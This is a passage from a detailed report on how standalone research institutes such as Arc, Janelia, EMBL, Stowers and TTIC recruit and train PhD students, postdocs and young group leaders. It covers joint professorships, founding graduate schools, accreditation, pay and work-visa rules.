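| Ignite Awards | $0.54 million | $0.55 million | $0.11 million |
| Cost of an instructor not teaching | – | – | $0.16 million |
| Total | $9.97 million | $9.82 million | $0.87 million |

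These sums are small for universities of this size, but they matter to the departments and professors who receive them. Stanford and UCSF got almost equal amounts, and Berkeley got about a tenth as much as either, which follows the same pattern as the appointments.

Innovation Investigators are professors who keep their labs on campus and get $1 million from Arc over five years to spend as they like. Ignite Awards are one-time gifts of $100,000. Neither program brings PhD students to Palo Alto, but both give Arc supporters in the departments that decide on its joint appointments. They can also help Arc recruit. Jain was one of the first Innovation Investigators in 2023 and became a Core Investigator the next year.

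### How UCSF reviews such agreements

A partnership like this also affects professors who don't join it, because their university may appoint colleagues who work elsewhere and their students may leave campus for another lab. Under a UCSF memorandum of May 2023, the Academic Senate can comment on new agreements of this kind but can't veto them. The memorandum is a rare public record of how much say the faculty get.

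The memorandum also covers agreements with foundations and medical research organizations. The chancellor's office must tell the Senate when it is negotiating such an agreement. The chair of the Graduate Council, the chair of the Committee on Research, or both then review the draft for problems with members of their committees. Reviewers must respect any confidentiality terms, so they may not be able to consult other professors.

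Under the memorandum, UCSF's chancellor can also sign a non-binding outline of terms before anyone negotiates the final agreement. The chancellor has to notify the Senate but doesn't have to wait for its comments, so the two sides may already have settled the main points by the time the Senate sees a full draft. The Senate can still catch practical problems, such as a clause that conflicts with the rules for thesis committees.

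UCSF adopted the memorandum about 17 months after joining Arc. The memorandum does not mention Arc, and there is no public evidence that Arc prompted it. It applies to new agreements, so an institute that wanted a similar partnership with UCSF today would have to go through this review.

### Undergraduates who never come to Palo Alto

In 2026 Arc started the AIxBio Fellows Program for undergraduates who want to use AI to answer biological questions. The program requires no joint appointments. Teams of two or three propose a project and work on it for 6 to 12 months from wherever they study in North America. Arc matches individual applicants with a team and a project.

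Fellows get a stipend, computing resources and a mentor, whom they meet by video every week. They can become co-authors on papers. The work takes about 10 hours a week alongside their courses, according to Arc Institute's *Arc AIxBio Fellows Program for Undergrads*. Goodarzi said in Arc Institute's *Announcing the Arc AIxBio Fellows Program for Undergrads* that the stipend would be full-time over the summer.

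Arc planned to take two to four teams, but it got more than 300 applications and took five teams, with 13 students in all, according to Arc Institute's *Introducing the 2026 Arc AIxBio Fellows*. Two of the mentors are postdocs in Goodarzi's lab, one is an Arc Science Fellow who leads a small lab, and one leads machine learning work on Arc's model of the cell. The fifth is a professor at McGill University in Montreal, where that team's three members study.

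None of the 13 students came from Stanford or Berkeley. They study at McGill, Harvard, MIT, Johns Hopkins, Cornell, Vanderbilt, and the universities of Pennsylvania and Toronto. Arc's third partner, UCSF, trains mainly graduate and professional students. So Arc can reach students far beyond its three partners when it doesn't have to offer a degree or a lab bench. This works because the projects need only computers, so students can do them from a dorm room, unlike work that involves growing cells.

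The first projects began in May 2026, so it's too early to know whether fellows will go on to PhDs or jobs at Arc. The program is also very small relative to demand.

### The limits of joint professorships

Arc can't grow its PhD training faster than universities are willing to make appointments, whereas an institute that hires on its own needs only its own committee's approval. In 2023 UCSF reported that Arc expected to have as many as 15 Core Investigators by 2025. Arc had nine at the end of 2025, and it counted 14 labs by including its Science Fellows and two Innovation Investigators who work at Arc. Money, lab space or high standards may also have slowed hiring.

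Having three partners makes Arc less vulnerable than Janelia, which now depends on Johns Hopkins alone. If UCSF admitted fewer PhD students for a few years, Arc's Stanford labs could continue as usual. Its four UCSF labs would struggle to find students, though, because their professors couldn't simply switch to supervising Stanford students. The three universities also share many risks. A cut in federal research funding or a change in California law could affect all three at once.

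Arc promises Core Investigators freedom to pursue their research, while the university expects them to teach, sit on thesis committees and help run a department. An assistant professor on the tenure track has to satisfy the university's tenure committee as well as Arc's reviewers.

In 2024 Arc gave Berkeley $157,500 "to cover the cost of a UCB instructor not teaching classes". The tax listings don't name the instructor. If this is the usual price, it is modest compared with the cost of running a lab, and other institutes could also pay universities to reduce a professor's teaching. But a professor who teaches less also meets fewer students, and meeting students is a large part of why a faculty post is useful to an institute.

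The two posts can also end at different times. A tenured Stanford professor whose Arc term was not renewed would still have a job at Stanford, but would lose the Arc lab and its guaranteed funding. Students in the lab would still be enrolled and could finish their degrees, but they might have to move in the middle of a thesis to a lab whose PI now had to apply for grants.

Location is probably the hardest part of the model to copy. Arc's building is in the Stanford Research Park, close to the Stanford campus. UCSF and Berkeley are more than 30 miles away, and the trip can take well over an hour in traffic. A UCSF student who joins an Arc lab probably has to choose between a long commute and living far from classmates. The distance may be one reason Berkeley has provided only one Core Investigator, though UCSF has provided four.

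The arrangement also has drawbacks for the partner universities. Goodarzi remained a UCSF professor when his lab moved to Palo Alto, but students and colleagues who used to drop in on the lab now have to travel. When a lab moves, equipment and postdocs go with it. Universities also use the overhead on outside grants to pay for buildings and administration. Core Investigators can keep their federal grants, but Arc's funding gives them less reason to apply for new ones.

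A large university can easily absorb one or two such moves, but if Arc reached 15 Core Investigators by recruiting mainly from existing faculty, a few departments could lose several active labs. Coordinated searches avoid much of this problem by bringing in people from outside, so universities have a good reason to prefer them even though they take longer.

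## Other arrangements, from the Allen Institute to an institute's own degree

Janelia and Arc Institute both depend on universities for every PhD student, but in different ways. Among other institutes, the Allen Institute in Seattle relies mainly on scientists it employs. The Whitehead Institute shares its PIs with a single department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), while the European Molecular Biology Laboratory runs a PhD program whose students enroll at many universities. A few institutes have founded graduate schools and award PhDs themselves.

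### The Allen Institute: staff scientists and a few fellows

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his sister Jody started the Allen Institute in 2003. The nonprofit has about 825 employees and does large-scale research in neuroscience, cell biology and immunology. Its staff do much of the work that students and postdocs would do in a university lab.

The Allen Institute doesn't seem to have a joint PhD program with the University of Washington or any other university, or to publish how many PhD students work there. Students would most likely come to work there through a scientist who also has a university post. For example, Jay Shendure is lead scientific director of the Seattle Hub for Synthetic Biology and belongs to the University of Washington School of Medicine, according to the institute. Students in such a scientist's university lab could presumably work on projects at the institute,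 but each case would depend on the scientist and the university.

Postdocs have a clearer route through the Shanahan Foundation Fellowship, a three-year post that the institute hosts with the University of Washington's Computational Neuroscience Center. The fellowship brings people with a PhD in a quantitative field, such as computer science, physics or mathematics, into neuroscience, according to *Shanahan Foundation Fellowship at the Interface of Data and Neuroscience*, a listing on the National Society of Black Engineers' job board. The round that closed in December 2025 encouraged new PhDs from outside neuroscience to apply their skills to the institute's datasets, according to World Wide's *Research Fellow*.

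An institute that relies on staff has nearly full control over who works on what. A team can spend years on one dataset without having to find a separate thesis for each member, which is also why Janelia's leaders preferred staff scientists for long projects. But the institute gives up most of the new ideas and well-tested recruits that students can bring, and it depends on universities to train the people it hires. The Shanahan fellowship partly makes up for this by letting the institute teach neuroscience to people who learned their mathematics elsewhere.

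### The Whitehead Institute: one university department

The Whitehead Institute for Biomedical Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has run its own governance, finances and research since 1982. It has a teaching affiliation with nearby MIT, according to its *About Whitehead*. Whitehead and MIT's biology department jointly appoint the institute's PIs, called Members. Whitehead alone pays their salaries and funds their research, according to Whitehead Institute (2025).

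A PhD student can therefore presumably apply to MIT's biology program, rotate in a Whitehead lab and stay there for the thesis, as in any other lab in the department. A Stanford student joins an Arc lab in much the same way, but Whitehead's arrangement is easier to run because its Members all go through the same department.

The drawback is that one department has a say in every Member Whitehead hires. If Stanford turned down a scientist Arc wanted, Arc could still approach UCSF or Berkeley. Whitehead has no obvious alternative, and a candidate whose work falls partly outside biology could be hard to appoint. A cut in the biology department's PhD admissions would also affect all of Whitehead's labs.

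Whitehead has barely grown under this arrangement, though it may have wanted to stay small. It had 14 Members and 6 Fellows (early-career scientists) according to an archived 2009 version of its website, and 22 Members and Fellows in all according to Whitehead Institute's *Annual Report* (2022).

The Whitehead Institute has many trainees for its size, though. About 300 undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and visiting scientists take part in its research, according to LittleSis' undated profile, *Whitehead Institute*. That is roughly 14 for each Member or Fellow, or three times the size of the average Janelia lab. The profile does not count PhD students separately.

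An institute needs little more than money and good candidates to follow Whitehead's approach, because the university already has the students, courses and exams. But the institute must be near a university with a strong department in its field.

### EMBL: one program, many universities

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) is an intergovernmental organization with six sites: Heidelberg and Hamburg in Germany, Grenoble in France, Rome, Barcelona, and Hinxton in England. It has run its own PhD program since 1983. In 2025 the program had 235 students, took in 49 and graduated 58, according to EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It received 2,949 applications, about 60 for each new student.

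EMBL chooses the students first and a university enrolls them later, which reverses the order at Janelia and Arc. EMBL's *Fellowship rates* and its main program page describe the steps:

1. Students apply to EMBL in one of two recruitment rounds a year, which cover all six sites.
2. In the first year, they take a nine-week course in molecular biology together in Heidelberg.
3. Each student gets a thesis advisory committee made up of the supervisor, two other EMBL advisors and one advisor from a university.
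4. After the committee's first meeting, the student enrolls at the university of their choice.
5. The committee meets the student every year. The university sets the rules for the thesis and its defense, and awards the degree.

EMBL's fellowship lasts three and a half years, and EMBL can extend it by six months. The average PhD there takes around four years, so a typical student probably needs the extension.

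This arrangement gives EMBL control over admissions, so no single university can reduce its supply of students the way Johns Hopkins can reduce Janelia's. The shared course also gives students a group of peers, even if they then spread across four or five countries. The arrangement is easier in Europe because PhD students there usually arrive with a master's degree and take few courses, so a university has less to provide than in the United States.

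EMBL leaves the final decision on the degree to the university where the student is enrolled. EMBL students enrolled at the University of Cambridge, for example, submit annual reports to their advisory committee, and a Cambridge degree committee must approve the PhD after an oral exam. Students in neighboring labs may face different rules, depending on where they enrolled.

EMBL has had the right to award its own PhD since 1997, but it chose to award degrees jointly with universities to "integrate our students into national academic networks", according to PhDstudies' *PhD Program in Biology and Molecular Biology*. EMBL had 24 partner universities in 17 countries at the time of that listing. It still requires every student to register with a university, though some can get a joint degree that also carries EMBL's name. This is good evidence that a well-known institute with hundreds of students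 can consider a university's degree more valuable to them than its own.

The central program is expensive to copy. EMBL spent about €29 million on training and outreach in 2025, or 8% of its budget. That money also supported 40 courses for outside scientists, 27 conferences and public events, so the PhD program's share is unclear. EMBL can spread the cost over more than 80 research groups. An institute with ten labs might take five students a year, which is too few to justify nine weeks of teaching.

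### NIH: one student at a time

An institute that wants only a few students can model its program on NIH's individual partnerships, because NIH arranges them one at a time and has no class to fill. According to an archived NIH page from 2009, the NIH scientist who agrees to host a student decides whether to admit that student to the partnership.

A central office still handles some of the work after the host decides. NIH sponsors J-1 visas for foreign students on individual partnerships, and every student has to pass a federal background check. Students who move to the area can get $1,500 toward moving costs.

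NIH's institutional partnerships are closer to Janelia's joint program. Students have to spend time on both campuses, and NIH gives them money to travel between the two. Applications generally open in August and close in December. According to NIH, foreign students already in a PhD program could not get tuition support through these partnerships in 2009, so their universities or other funders had to pay.

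An institute can start an individual partnership quickly, because only one PI, one student and one university have to agree on terms, and nobody commits to another student next year. The institute can also turn down anyone it doesn't want. But it can't plan on a steady number of students, and it has almost no influence on what they learned before they arrived. The students also have no cohort at the institute unless it creates one through seminars and social events.

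### How to found a graduate school

A new American graduate school needs both permission from the state to award degrees and accreditation from an outside agency, which checks its finances, governance and teaching. Many schools enroll students before they are accredited, because accreditors want to see graduates before giving full approval. The first students therefore risk earning a degree that others won't recognize.

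The Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City, Missouri, operated as a research institute before it added a graduate school. Jim Stowers, founder of the investment firm American Century Investments, and his wife Virginia opened the institute in 2000. When it announced the school, it had more than 20 independent research programs and nearly 500 researchers and support staff (Stowers Institute, 2011). Its chief executive, David Chao, expected the school to complement the institute's "successful collaborations with other graduate schools".

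The Stowers Institute set up its graduate school as a separate nonprofit corporation with the institute as its only member, according to *Our Graduate School*. The institute's scientists are the faculty. The school has to reapply to Missouri every year for permission to operate.

Accreditation took about six years. Betty Drees, the school's president at the time, said in the Stowers Institute's *Partners in innovative education* (2024) that this was very fast compared with the average. The review covered the bylaws, the curriculum, how the school selects and evaluates students, and its formal relationship with the institute. Drees said the hardest part for any school is to assess its program, use the results to improve it, and put resources where they are needed.

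The Higher Learning Commission (2021), the accreditor, approved the school in November 2021 without raising any concerns. The approval covers only master's and doctoral degrees in biology, so the school can't add a PhD in another field without further approval. The commission scheduled another full review for 2025–26.

When Stowers Institute (2021) announced the news five days later, the school had 40 students and 23 PhD graduates. Nearly all the graduates must have earned their degrees before the school was accredited. That doesn't seem to have ruined their prospects. The first graduate became a principal scientist at the biotech company Genentech, and a member of the first class got a faculty job at Colorado State University. The institute chose to publicize these cases, though, and both scientists had trained in labs that were already well known.

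The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) did things in a different order. It began as a school, and its parent, a Japanese university called the Toyota Technological Institute, had to find a site and hire faculty before it could teach anyone. TTIC's *Timeline* gives the steps:

- In 1999 the parent's president, Mitsuru Nagasawa, proposed a computer science school in the United States about the size of one department.
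- A team visited about five universities and in 2000 recommended the University of Chicago as a partner.
- TTIC opened in a University of Chicago building in 2001, under a memorandum of understanding. Six of the university's computer science professors later helped guide its first faculty hires.
- Illinois approved the institute in 2002 and let it award master's degrees and PhDs in August 2003.
- That year TTIC and the university also agreed to let their students take each other's courses, and TTIC told the Higher Learning Commission that it would seek accreditation.
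- Three PhD students started in September 2004. One of them earned TTIC's first PhD in September 2009, and accreditation followed on October 1.

| Milestone | TTIC | Stowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal or announcement | 1999 | 2011 |
| First PhD students | 2004 | 2012 |
| First PhD | 2009 | 2016 |
| Accreditation | 2009 | 2021 |
| Time from proposal or announcement to first PhD | 10 years | 5 years |

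Stowers got to its first PhD in half the time mainly because it already had labs, money and PIs. Its planning must also have started before the announcement. Neither school could do much to shorten the four or five years a PhD takes.

The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical institute in Grand Rapids, Michigan, won accreditation two years after its graduate school became a formal candidate, and said that candidacy usually takes four years (Van Andel Institute, 2013). TTIC was a candidate for a little over four years, according to UnivStats' *Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago Accreditation*.

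TTIC and Stowers would both have missed California's five-year deadline for accreditation unless the state had given them extra time. TTIC was accredited six years after Illinois let it award degrees, and Stowers nine years after its first class started.

A school also has to keep its accreditation. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute on Long Island, founded its graduate school in 1998 and got its accreditation from the New York State Board of Regents. In 2021 the Regents voted to stop accrediting colleges and universities from May 2023, according to the laboratory's *CSHL graduate school receives new accreditation*. Although the school had done nothing wrong, the laboratory had to apply to another accreditor, the New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE), which approved it in 2023 and plans its next full visit for fall 2027, according to NECHE's *Cold Spring Harbor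 Laboratory*.

### What a school costs

TTIC is the only one of these schools with detailed public figures on its founding money. Its timeline lists $270 million in gifts and pledges, with $167 million from the Toyota Motor company and $103 million from the Japanese parent. Part of TTIC's funding is income from a fund of about $200 million, according to its *General Questions*. If it spends 4 to 5% of the fund a year, as many endowments do, that comes to $8–10 million.

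TTIC's $200 million endowment supports a small faculty. The institute planned for 16 tenured or tenure-track professors and 14 research assistant professors, who have three-year posts with no teaching duties. Regular professors teach one course a year. Even with the endowment, they typically win outside grants to pay for their students and their own summer salaries.

Most of this is the cost of running a research department, which an existing institute already pays. Stowers had to add courses, a few officials, stipends and the accreditation work, but it does not seem to have published the cost of these additions. By the time it was accredited, the school had a president, a dean and a director of accreditation and certification.

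### What an institute gains from its own degree

The main advantage of granting its own degree is that an institute controls the first year. Stowers students spend their first semester in seven two-week courses, which the institute's scientists teach and which all include experiments. They then rotate through three labs before choosing one. *Built differently* (Scanza, 2024) explains that by then they have met and worked with nearly every faculty member. In contrast, a Hopkins student who might join Janelia spends those months in Baltimore.

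The institute can also choose its own students and let any of its scientists supervise a thesis. Its PIs don't need faculty posts elsewhere, so a university committee can't slow its hiring, as one may have done with Arc's search in bioengineering.

In return, the institute gives up the university's name and has to convince applicants that its degree is as good as a university's. TTIC had three students in its first class, and its largest class, in 2024, had ten. It received a record 264 applications for the following year. Cold Spring Harbor started with six students in 1999 and has awarded more than 150 PhDs, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2025).

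The institute also takes on responsibilities that a partner would otherwise handle. If it closes a research program, it has to find new supervisors for the affected students itself, with fewer labs to choose from than a university. It may also still need a university for part of the teaching. TTIC students, for example, can take courses at the University of Chicago, which offers far more courses than TTIC's 16 professors could.

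### When an institute's own degree pays

An institute needs enough students to justify the fixed costs. Cold Spring Harbor's school enrolled more than 200 students in roughly its first 24 years, or eight or nine a year. Stowers took eleven new PhD students in 2025 and had eight graduates in May 2026, according to Stowers Institute's *Celebrating the 2026 Stowers Graduate School Graduates* (2026). Judging by these schools, about eight new students a year is enough. A school can also be much larger. St. Jude, a children's research hospital whose graduate school won accreditation in June 2026, has 142 students in four programs (St. Jude, 2026).

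An institute that admits only two students a year, roughly as many as Janelia's joint program, almost certainly has too few to justify granting its own degree. It would have eight or ten students in total but would still need a president, a dean and an accreditation officer.

A graduate school needs enough faculty to teach courses, sit on thesis committees and give students a real choice of labs. Stowers had 25 faculty members when it won accreditation, and TTIC, which had a large university next door, planned for 16 regular professors. An institute with five PIs could not offer much choice, and a student who fell out with a supervisor would have few other labs to join.

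An institute also has more reason to offer its own degree if universities teach its field poorly. Stowers had a mild version of this complaint. Scott Hawley, the founding dean, thought traditional programs required too many courses and asked, "what is the value of repeating the third and fourth years of college?" He objected to how universities taught biology, although the field had plenty of good departments.

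TTIC's parent, by contrast, opened its school partly to recruit faculty. It thought an American school was the best way to attract world-class computer scientists. TTIC's fields include machine learning, and its researchers have begun to get funding for AI safety. According to TTIC, Nikolaos Tsilivis won a grant for it in October 2026.

An institute in a new field has a stronger argument for offering its own degree, but its students take a greater risk. Graduates would have to explain both an unfamiliar school and an unfamiliar subject. Stowers and TTIC reduced this problem by offering degrees in biology and computer science, which employers already understand. A new institute could likewise teach its specialty within a conventional degree.

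The last reason to found a school is that universities refuse acceptable terms, for example by insisting on control of admissions or of the institute's patents. None of these institutes has given this as its reason. Stowers described its university partnerships as successful, and TTIC chose to set up next to a partner. Refusal by one university is also a weak reason to spend five to ten years working toward a first PhD, since the institute can ask another university or take students one at a time. An institute that does found a school will need one of those routes in the meantime.

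### Students per PI

Few institutes publish both the number of PhD students and the number of PIs. Stowers had 48 students in March 2024, according to Ingram's (2024), a Kansas City business magazine, and 21 PI labs, according to Scanza. Ingram's also counted 31 faculty members, but that figure includes other scientists, so the table uses the number of labs. EMBL's count of groups is approximate and may not be from the same year as its student count.

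| Institute | Who awards the PhD | PhD students | PIs or groups | Students per PI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMBL (2025) | A university, sometimes jointly with EMBL | 235 | More than 80 | Just under 3 |
| Stowers (2024) | Its own graduate school | 48 | 21 | 2.3 |
| Janelia (2019) | A partner university | About 19 | 41 | 0.5 |

EMBL and Stowers have similar numbers of students per PI, even though EMBL relies on universities to award degrees and Stowers awards its own. Both control admissions and run a program that introduces new students to the institute in their first year. Janelia does neither, and its small labs have less room for students. It is hard to separate these causes with only three institutes, but an institute that wants two or three students per PI can apparently get them without founding a school.

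## Hiring postdocs and early-career group leaders directly

Postdocs are the easiest trainees for a standalone institute to recruit, because it can advertise the job, choose the candidate and pay the salary without a university's approval. Some institutes also hire people straight from a PhD to run their own small labs.

### Postdocs at Janelia and Arc

Janelia appoints postdocs for one year at a time, for up to five years. Group leaders hire for their own labs throughout the year, and candidates can write to them directly. The system has hardly changed since the campus opened. Weir reported in *Janelia Farm staffing up* (2006) that postdocs applied to the lab that interested them and had their appointments reviewed every year.

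A Janelia lab that studies learning in fruit flies and bumblebees advertised a typical postdoc position for 2026. The postdoc leads a project and helps mentor students. Applicants submit a publication list, three references and a cover letter of up to four pages that includes a proposal for a project in the lab. According to Janelia's *Postdoctoral Scientist*, a postdoc in the first year after a PhD earns $74,200. Janelia also offers visa sponsorship and on-campus housing and childcare.

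Arc Institute pays slightly more, with a minimum of $80,000, according to Arc Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher, Horns Lab*. The exact salary depends on months of relevant postdoc experience and is not negotiable. The same rule applies in Patrick Hsu's lab. The extra $5,800 probably doesn't make up for the price of housing in Palo Alto, where Arc has no campus apartments like Janelia's.

Postdocs are paid more than students, but whoever supports a student must also cover tuition, which narrows the difference in cost. Arc's minimum postdoc pay is about $21,500 above Stanford's 2026–27 stipend for biosciences students.

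Postdocs have less protection than students, however. If a PhD student's relationship with a supervisor breaks down, the university still has a duty to the student and can help find another lab. A postdoc on a one-year appointment depends on one PI's decision to renew it. A foreign postdoc who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

### What a university would have added

Postdocs who want to become professors need some evidence that they can teach, but an institute has no undergraduates for them to teach. Janelia offers an online course on teaching methods, and postdocs who completed it have created courses for their colleagues, including an introduction to neuroscience. The Janelia Teaching Fellowship pays up to $3,000 a year in travel costs and honoraria for scientists invited to teach elsewhere. Recent fellows have taught in South Africa and at summer courses at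 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. A week or two of guest teaching is useful, but it provides much less experience than running a class for a semester.

A university also gives postdocs peers in a wider range of fields. Janelia had about 95 postdocs in 2019, enough for a social life and a seminar series, but nearly all worked in neuroscience, imaging or related fields. They share an HHMI-funded society with graduate students and staff scientists. Arc's postdocs can meet people more easily because Stanford is nearby. Arc Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher, ML for Biology, Hsu Lab* promises the chance to collaborate with people there and across the Bay Area.

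A university would also have given postdocs access to outside funding. Universities can pay some postdocs from federal training grants, and postdocs can win federal fellowships of their own. HHMI accepts neither at Janelia, and it has no institutional account in NIH's online grants system. This rules out NIH's K99 award, which supports a postdoc for up to two years and then provides money to take to a first faculty job.

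HHMI has worked around part of the problem through agreements with four private funders, including the Damon Runyon Cancer Research Foundation and the Helen Hay Whitney Foundation. A Janelia postdoc who wins one of their fellowships keeps the title while HHMI pays the costs. Under a similar agreement for a five-year award from the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, HHMI pays during the postdoc and the fund starts paying once the scientist becomes a professor.

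Postdocs at Janelia therefore don't have to write grant applications, but many will need to write them in their next job. Janelia runs a grant-writing workshop with a professional editor, which helps prepare them for this. It also offers six weeks of individual coaching on how to present a research program at a blackboard, a common part of faculty interviews.

### Arc's Science Fellows

Arc Institute's Science Fellows lead a small lab immediately after their doctorate. Arc called the scheme a "faculty-in-training program" when it began recruiting in late 2022. Arc employs the fellows for five years, with a formal check-in after three.

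Arc Institute's *Science Fellow*, an advertisement with a deadline of January 12, 2026, offers a base salary of $97,000 plus a 10% housing stipend, for a total of $106,700. The fellow also gets $300,000 a year to run a team of two to four people. Applicants had to finish their graduate training between spring 2024 and summer 2026. Clinicians could apply within a year of finishing their clinical training. Candidates could come from any institution, and those who needed a visa could apply.

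The budget is tight for a team of four, since four postdocs at Arc's minimum would cost $320,000 in salaries alone. A fellow who wants a full team would need to hire less expensive staff or win outside grants, which Grantable's *Arc Science Fellows Program* says fellows can apply for. The budget has grown from the $250,000 listed in Arc Institute's *Science Fellows Program* (2023), but the base salary was already $97,000 then, so inflation has reduced its value.

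Each fellow has a Core Investigator as a mentor and a mentorship committee that advises them throughout the five years. Arc also offers training in leadership, management, lab finances, and writing papers and grants. This is more formal support than most postdocs get. A new lab head needs it because someone who was a student a few months earlier now has to hire people, manage a budget and decide which projects to drop.

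Arc Institute planned to hire one or two fellows in each of the 2024 and 2026 rounds, and now lists three: Maya Arce, Uche Medoh and Jingtian Zhou. It is too early to judge how well the program works, because there are so few fellows and none of the current ones is more than a few years into the job.

### Whether a fellow can take PhD students

Arc's partner universities don't automatically give Science Fellows an academic appointment, according to Grantable. Fellows can hire postdocs as freely as any other PI at Arc, but the lack of a guaranteed appointment makes it harder for them to take on PhD students.

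Arc does not seem to have published a rule on whether fellows can supervise PhD students. UMass Chan Medical School, which has a similar fellows program, gives fellows their own lab space and lets them hire their own staff and postdocs, but requires a tenure-track professor to co-mentor any graduate student.

A Science Fellow would probably have much the same arrangement. Stanford lets outsiders serve only as co-advisors, so a Stanford professor would have to take formal responsibility for the thesis. The obvious choice would be the Core Investigator who mentors the fellow, if that person is at Stanford.

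A fellow would still have difficulty finding the student, because fellows have no faculty post through which to meet first-year students, and a five-year term barely leaves time for a thesis. A fellow's team is therefore likely to be mostly postdocs and research staff, who may also be hard to hire. An ambitious postdoc usually wants a supervisor whose reputation will help in the job market, and a fellow has had little time to build that reputation.

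### Janelia's early-career group leaders

Janelia has hired young lab heads since it opened. In 2006 it planned for 20 "fellows", each with a five-year appointment and up to two lab members, and 24 group leaders with up to six lab members each. By October of that year it had filled seven of the fellow posts.

By 2019, 20% of group leaders, or about eight people across 41 labs, had come directly from graduate training. Rubin and O'Shea judged these hires a success and planned to make more. They were assessing their own policy and did not publish a comparison with group leaders who had done a postdoc.

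Rubin and O'Shea argued in part that new assistant professors soon stop doing experiments because grants, teaching and management take up their time. A small lab with guaranteed money lets a young scientist keep working at the bench. They also hoped that recruiting earlier would bring in a more diverse group, since many women and people from underrepresented groups leave research before the usual age for such jobs.

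At Janelia, people who were ready to lead a lab without a postdoc rarely put themselves forward, so the institute had to seek them out. An institute that plans to rely on open advertisements may miss such people. A strong student may not apply because everyone around them assumes that a postdoc comes next. It helps if someone the student trusts suggests the idea.

The terms now apply to all newly appointed group leaders, whether or not they have done a postdoc. In a search for computational and theoretical scientists that closed in November 2025, Janelia invited applications from late-stage graduate students as well as postdocs, junior professors and people in industry. Janelia pays for two scientists in the lab during the five-year first term and for four in the second. Rubin and O'Shea thought two lab members at Janelia were worth about five at a university, because the group leader works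 in the lab and shared facilities do much of the technical work.

Under Janelia's 2019 rules, a group leader who completed ten years could compete for a "transfer ticket" to continue as an HHMI investigator at another institution. Those who did not pass the ten-year review would get two years of transitional funding, worth roughly $1.5 million. Few institutes could afford to match this support, which makes a job without tenure far less risky because a scientist who brings money is much easier for a university to hire.

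### Theory Fellows

Theory Fellows at Janelia are somewhere between postdocs and group leaders. The program is for early-career scientists with a background in mathematics, physics, computer science or engineering who want to work on biology. Appointments last three years. Fellows pursue their own research, with one or more group leaders as mentors, and can start collaborations with experimental labs to test their ideas.

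Janelia's *Theory Fellow*, the advertisement for the round that closed in November 2025, offers full internal funding and a "generous computer and travel budget" but doesn't mention a team. Graduate students can apply before they finish their PhD. Janelia lists six current fellows, compared with Arc's three Science Fellows. A theorist needs no bench or technicians, so the institute can give a new PhD real independence for little more than the cost of a postdoc.

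| Post | Length | Team | Mentoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janelia postdoc | One year at a time, up to five | None | The group leader who hired the postdoc |
| Janelia Theory Fellow | Three years | None mentioned | One or more group leaders |
| Janelia group leader (new) | Up to ten years, with a review at five | Two paid scientists, then four | Senior advisors |
| Arc Science Fellow | Five years, with a check-in at three | Two to four people | A Core Investigator and a committee |

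### Work visas

An institute that hires directly also has to handle immigration itself. According to an undated Janelia flyer, about 20% of its roughly 600 employees were hired through a work visa, and those hires came from 50 countries. The flyer probably dates from around 2019 or 2020, because it describes a competition to choose a new research area that Janelia was planning then.

The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Demand usually exceeds supply, so most companies have to enter a lottery.

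Research institutes can usually avoid the H-1B lottery because the Immigration and Nationality Act exempts universities, nonprofits affiliated with a university, and nonprofit research organizations from the annual cap. An institute like Janelia or Arc should qualify as a research organization on its own. An affiliation agreement with a university could still help a nonprofit that does research alongside a lot of other work, because it offers a second way to qualify. The exemption is tied to the job, so a postdoc who leaves an exempt institute for a company will usually have to enter the lottery then.

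Ellis' *Arc Institute H1B Salaries* (2026), which compiles employers' filings with the Labor Department, lists five molecular biology postdocs among Arc's H-1B filings for 2025, with salaries of $80,000 to $85,000, and five staff scientists, with a median salary of $125,000. Employers submit these filings before they apply for a visa, so the numbers don't show how many people came to Arc.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered a fee of $100,000 for new H-1B petitions, which had previously cost employers $2,000 to $5,000. The fee also applied to employers exempt from the cap, and the Association of American Universities joined the US Chamber of Commerce in suing to stop it. The fee would exceed a year's pay for a postdoc at Arc's minimum salary and use up a third of the annual budget of a Science Fellow's lab.

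The order mainly affected people outside the United States who did not already have an H-1B visa, according to the law blog Employment Law Worldview. Foreign citizens already in the country on student visas were exempt, so an institute could hire a foreign student who had just finished a PhD at Stanford without paying the fee, but usually had to pay it for one who had just finished at the University of Cambridge.

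The fee was not in force as of September 2026, although the legal fight continues:

- In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled against the universities and the Chamber of Commerce, who appealed.
- In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported.
- On July 24 an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The immigration agency agreed four days later to stop collecting the fee, according to AILA's *CA1 Denies Government's Request for Stay on Order Finding $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association.
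- On September 18 Trump extended the order for another year anyway, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

The law firm Fredrikson does not expect a final decision from the appeals court until 2027, and the case could then go to the Supreme Court. The agency has said it still plans to collect the fee if the courts allow it. It is unclear whether that would include petitions filed while the fee was blocked, so an institute that hires from abroad now may want to set money aside.

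The order does not cover J-1 exchange visas, which many American universities use for foreign postdocs. An institute needs State Department approval to sponsor them itself. Some J-1 holders have to go home for two years before they can switch to an H-1B, so the visa is a poor fit for someone the institute hopes to keep.

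## What students gain and risk, and what is known of their careers

A postdoc at a standalone institute has one employer, while a PhD student is enrolled at a university, works in the institute's building and may be paid by either or both. The student usually gets a lab with secure funding and equipment that few university labs can afford. The risk is that many of the student's rights depend on who formally pays the stipend, which few applicants think to ask about.

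### Pay, tuition and health insurance

Stanford's first contract with its graduate workers' union runs from November 2024 to August 2027. SGWU's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2024) sets a minimum salary of $58,460 for research assistants in 2026–27, the same amount Stanford Biosciences offers its new students. This is for a 50% appointment, which averages 20 hours of assigned work a week. The contract does not limit the research a student does toward the degree.

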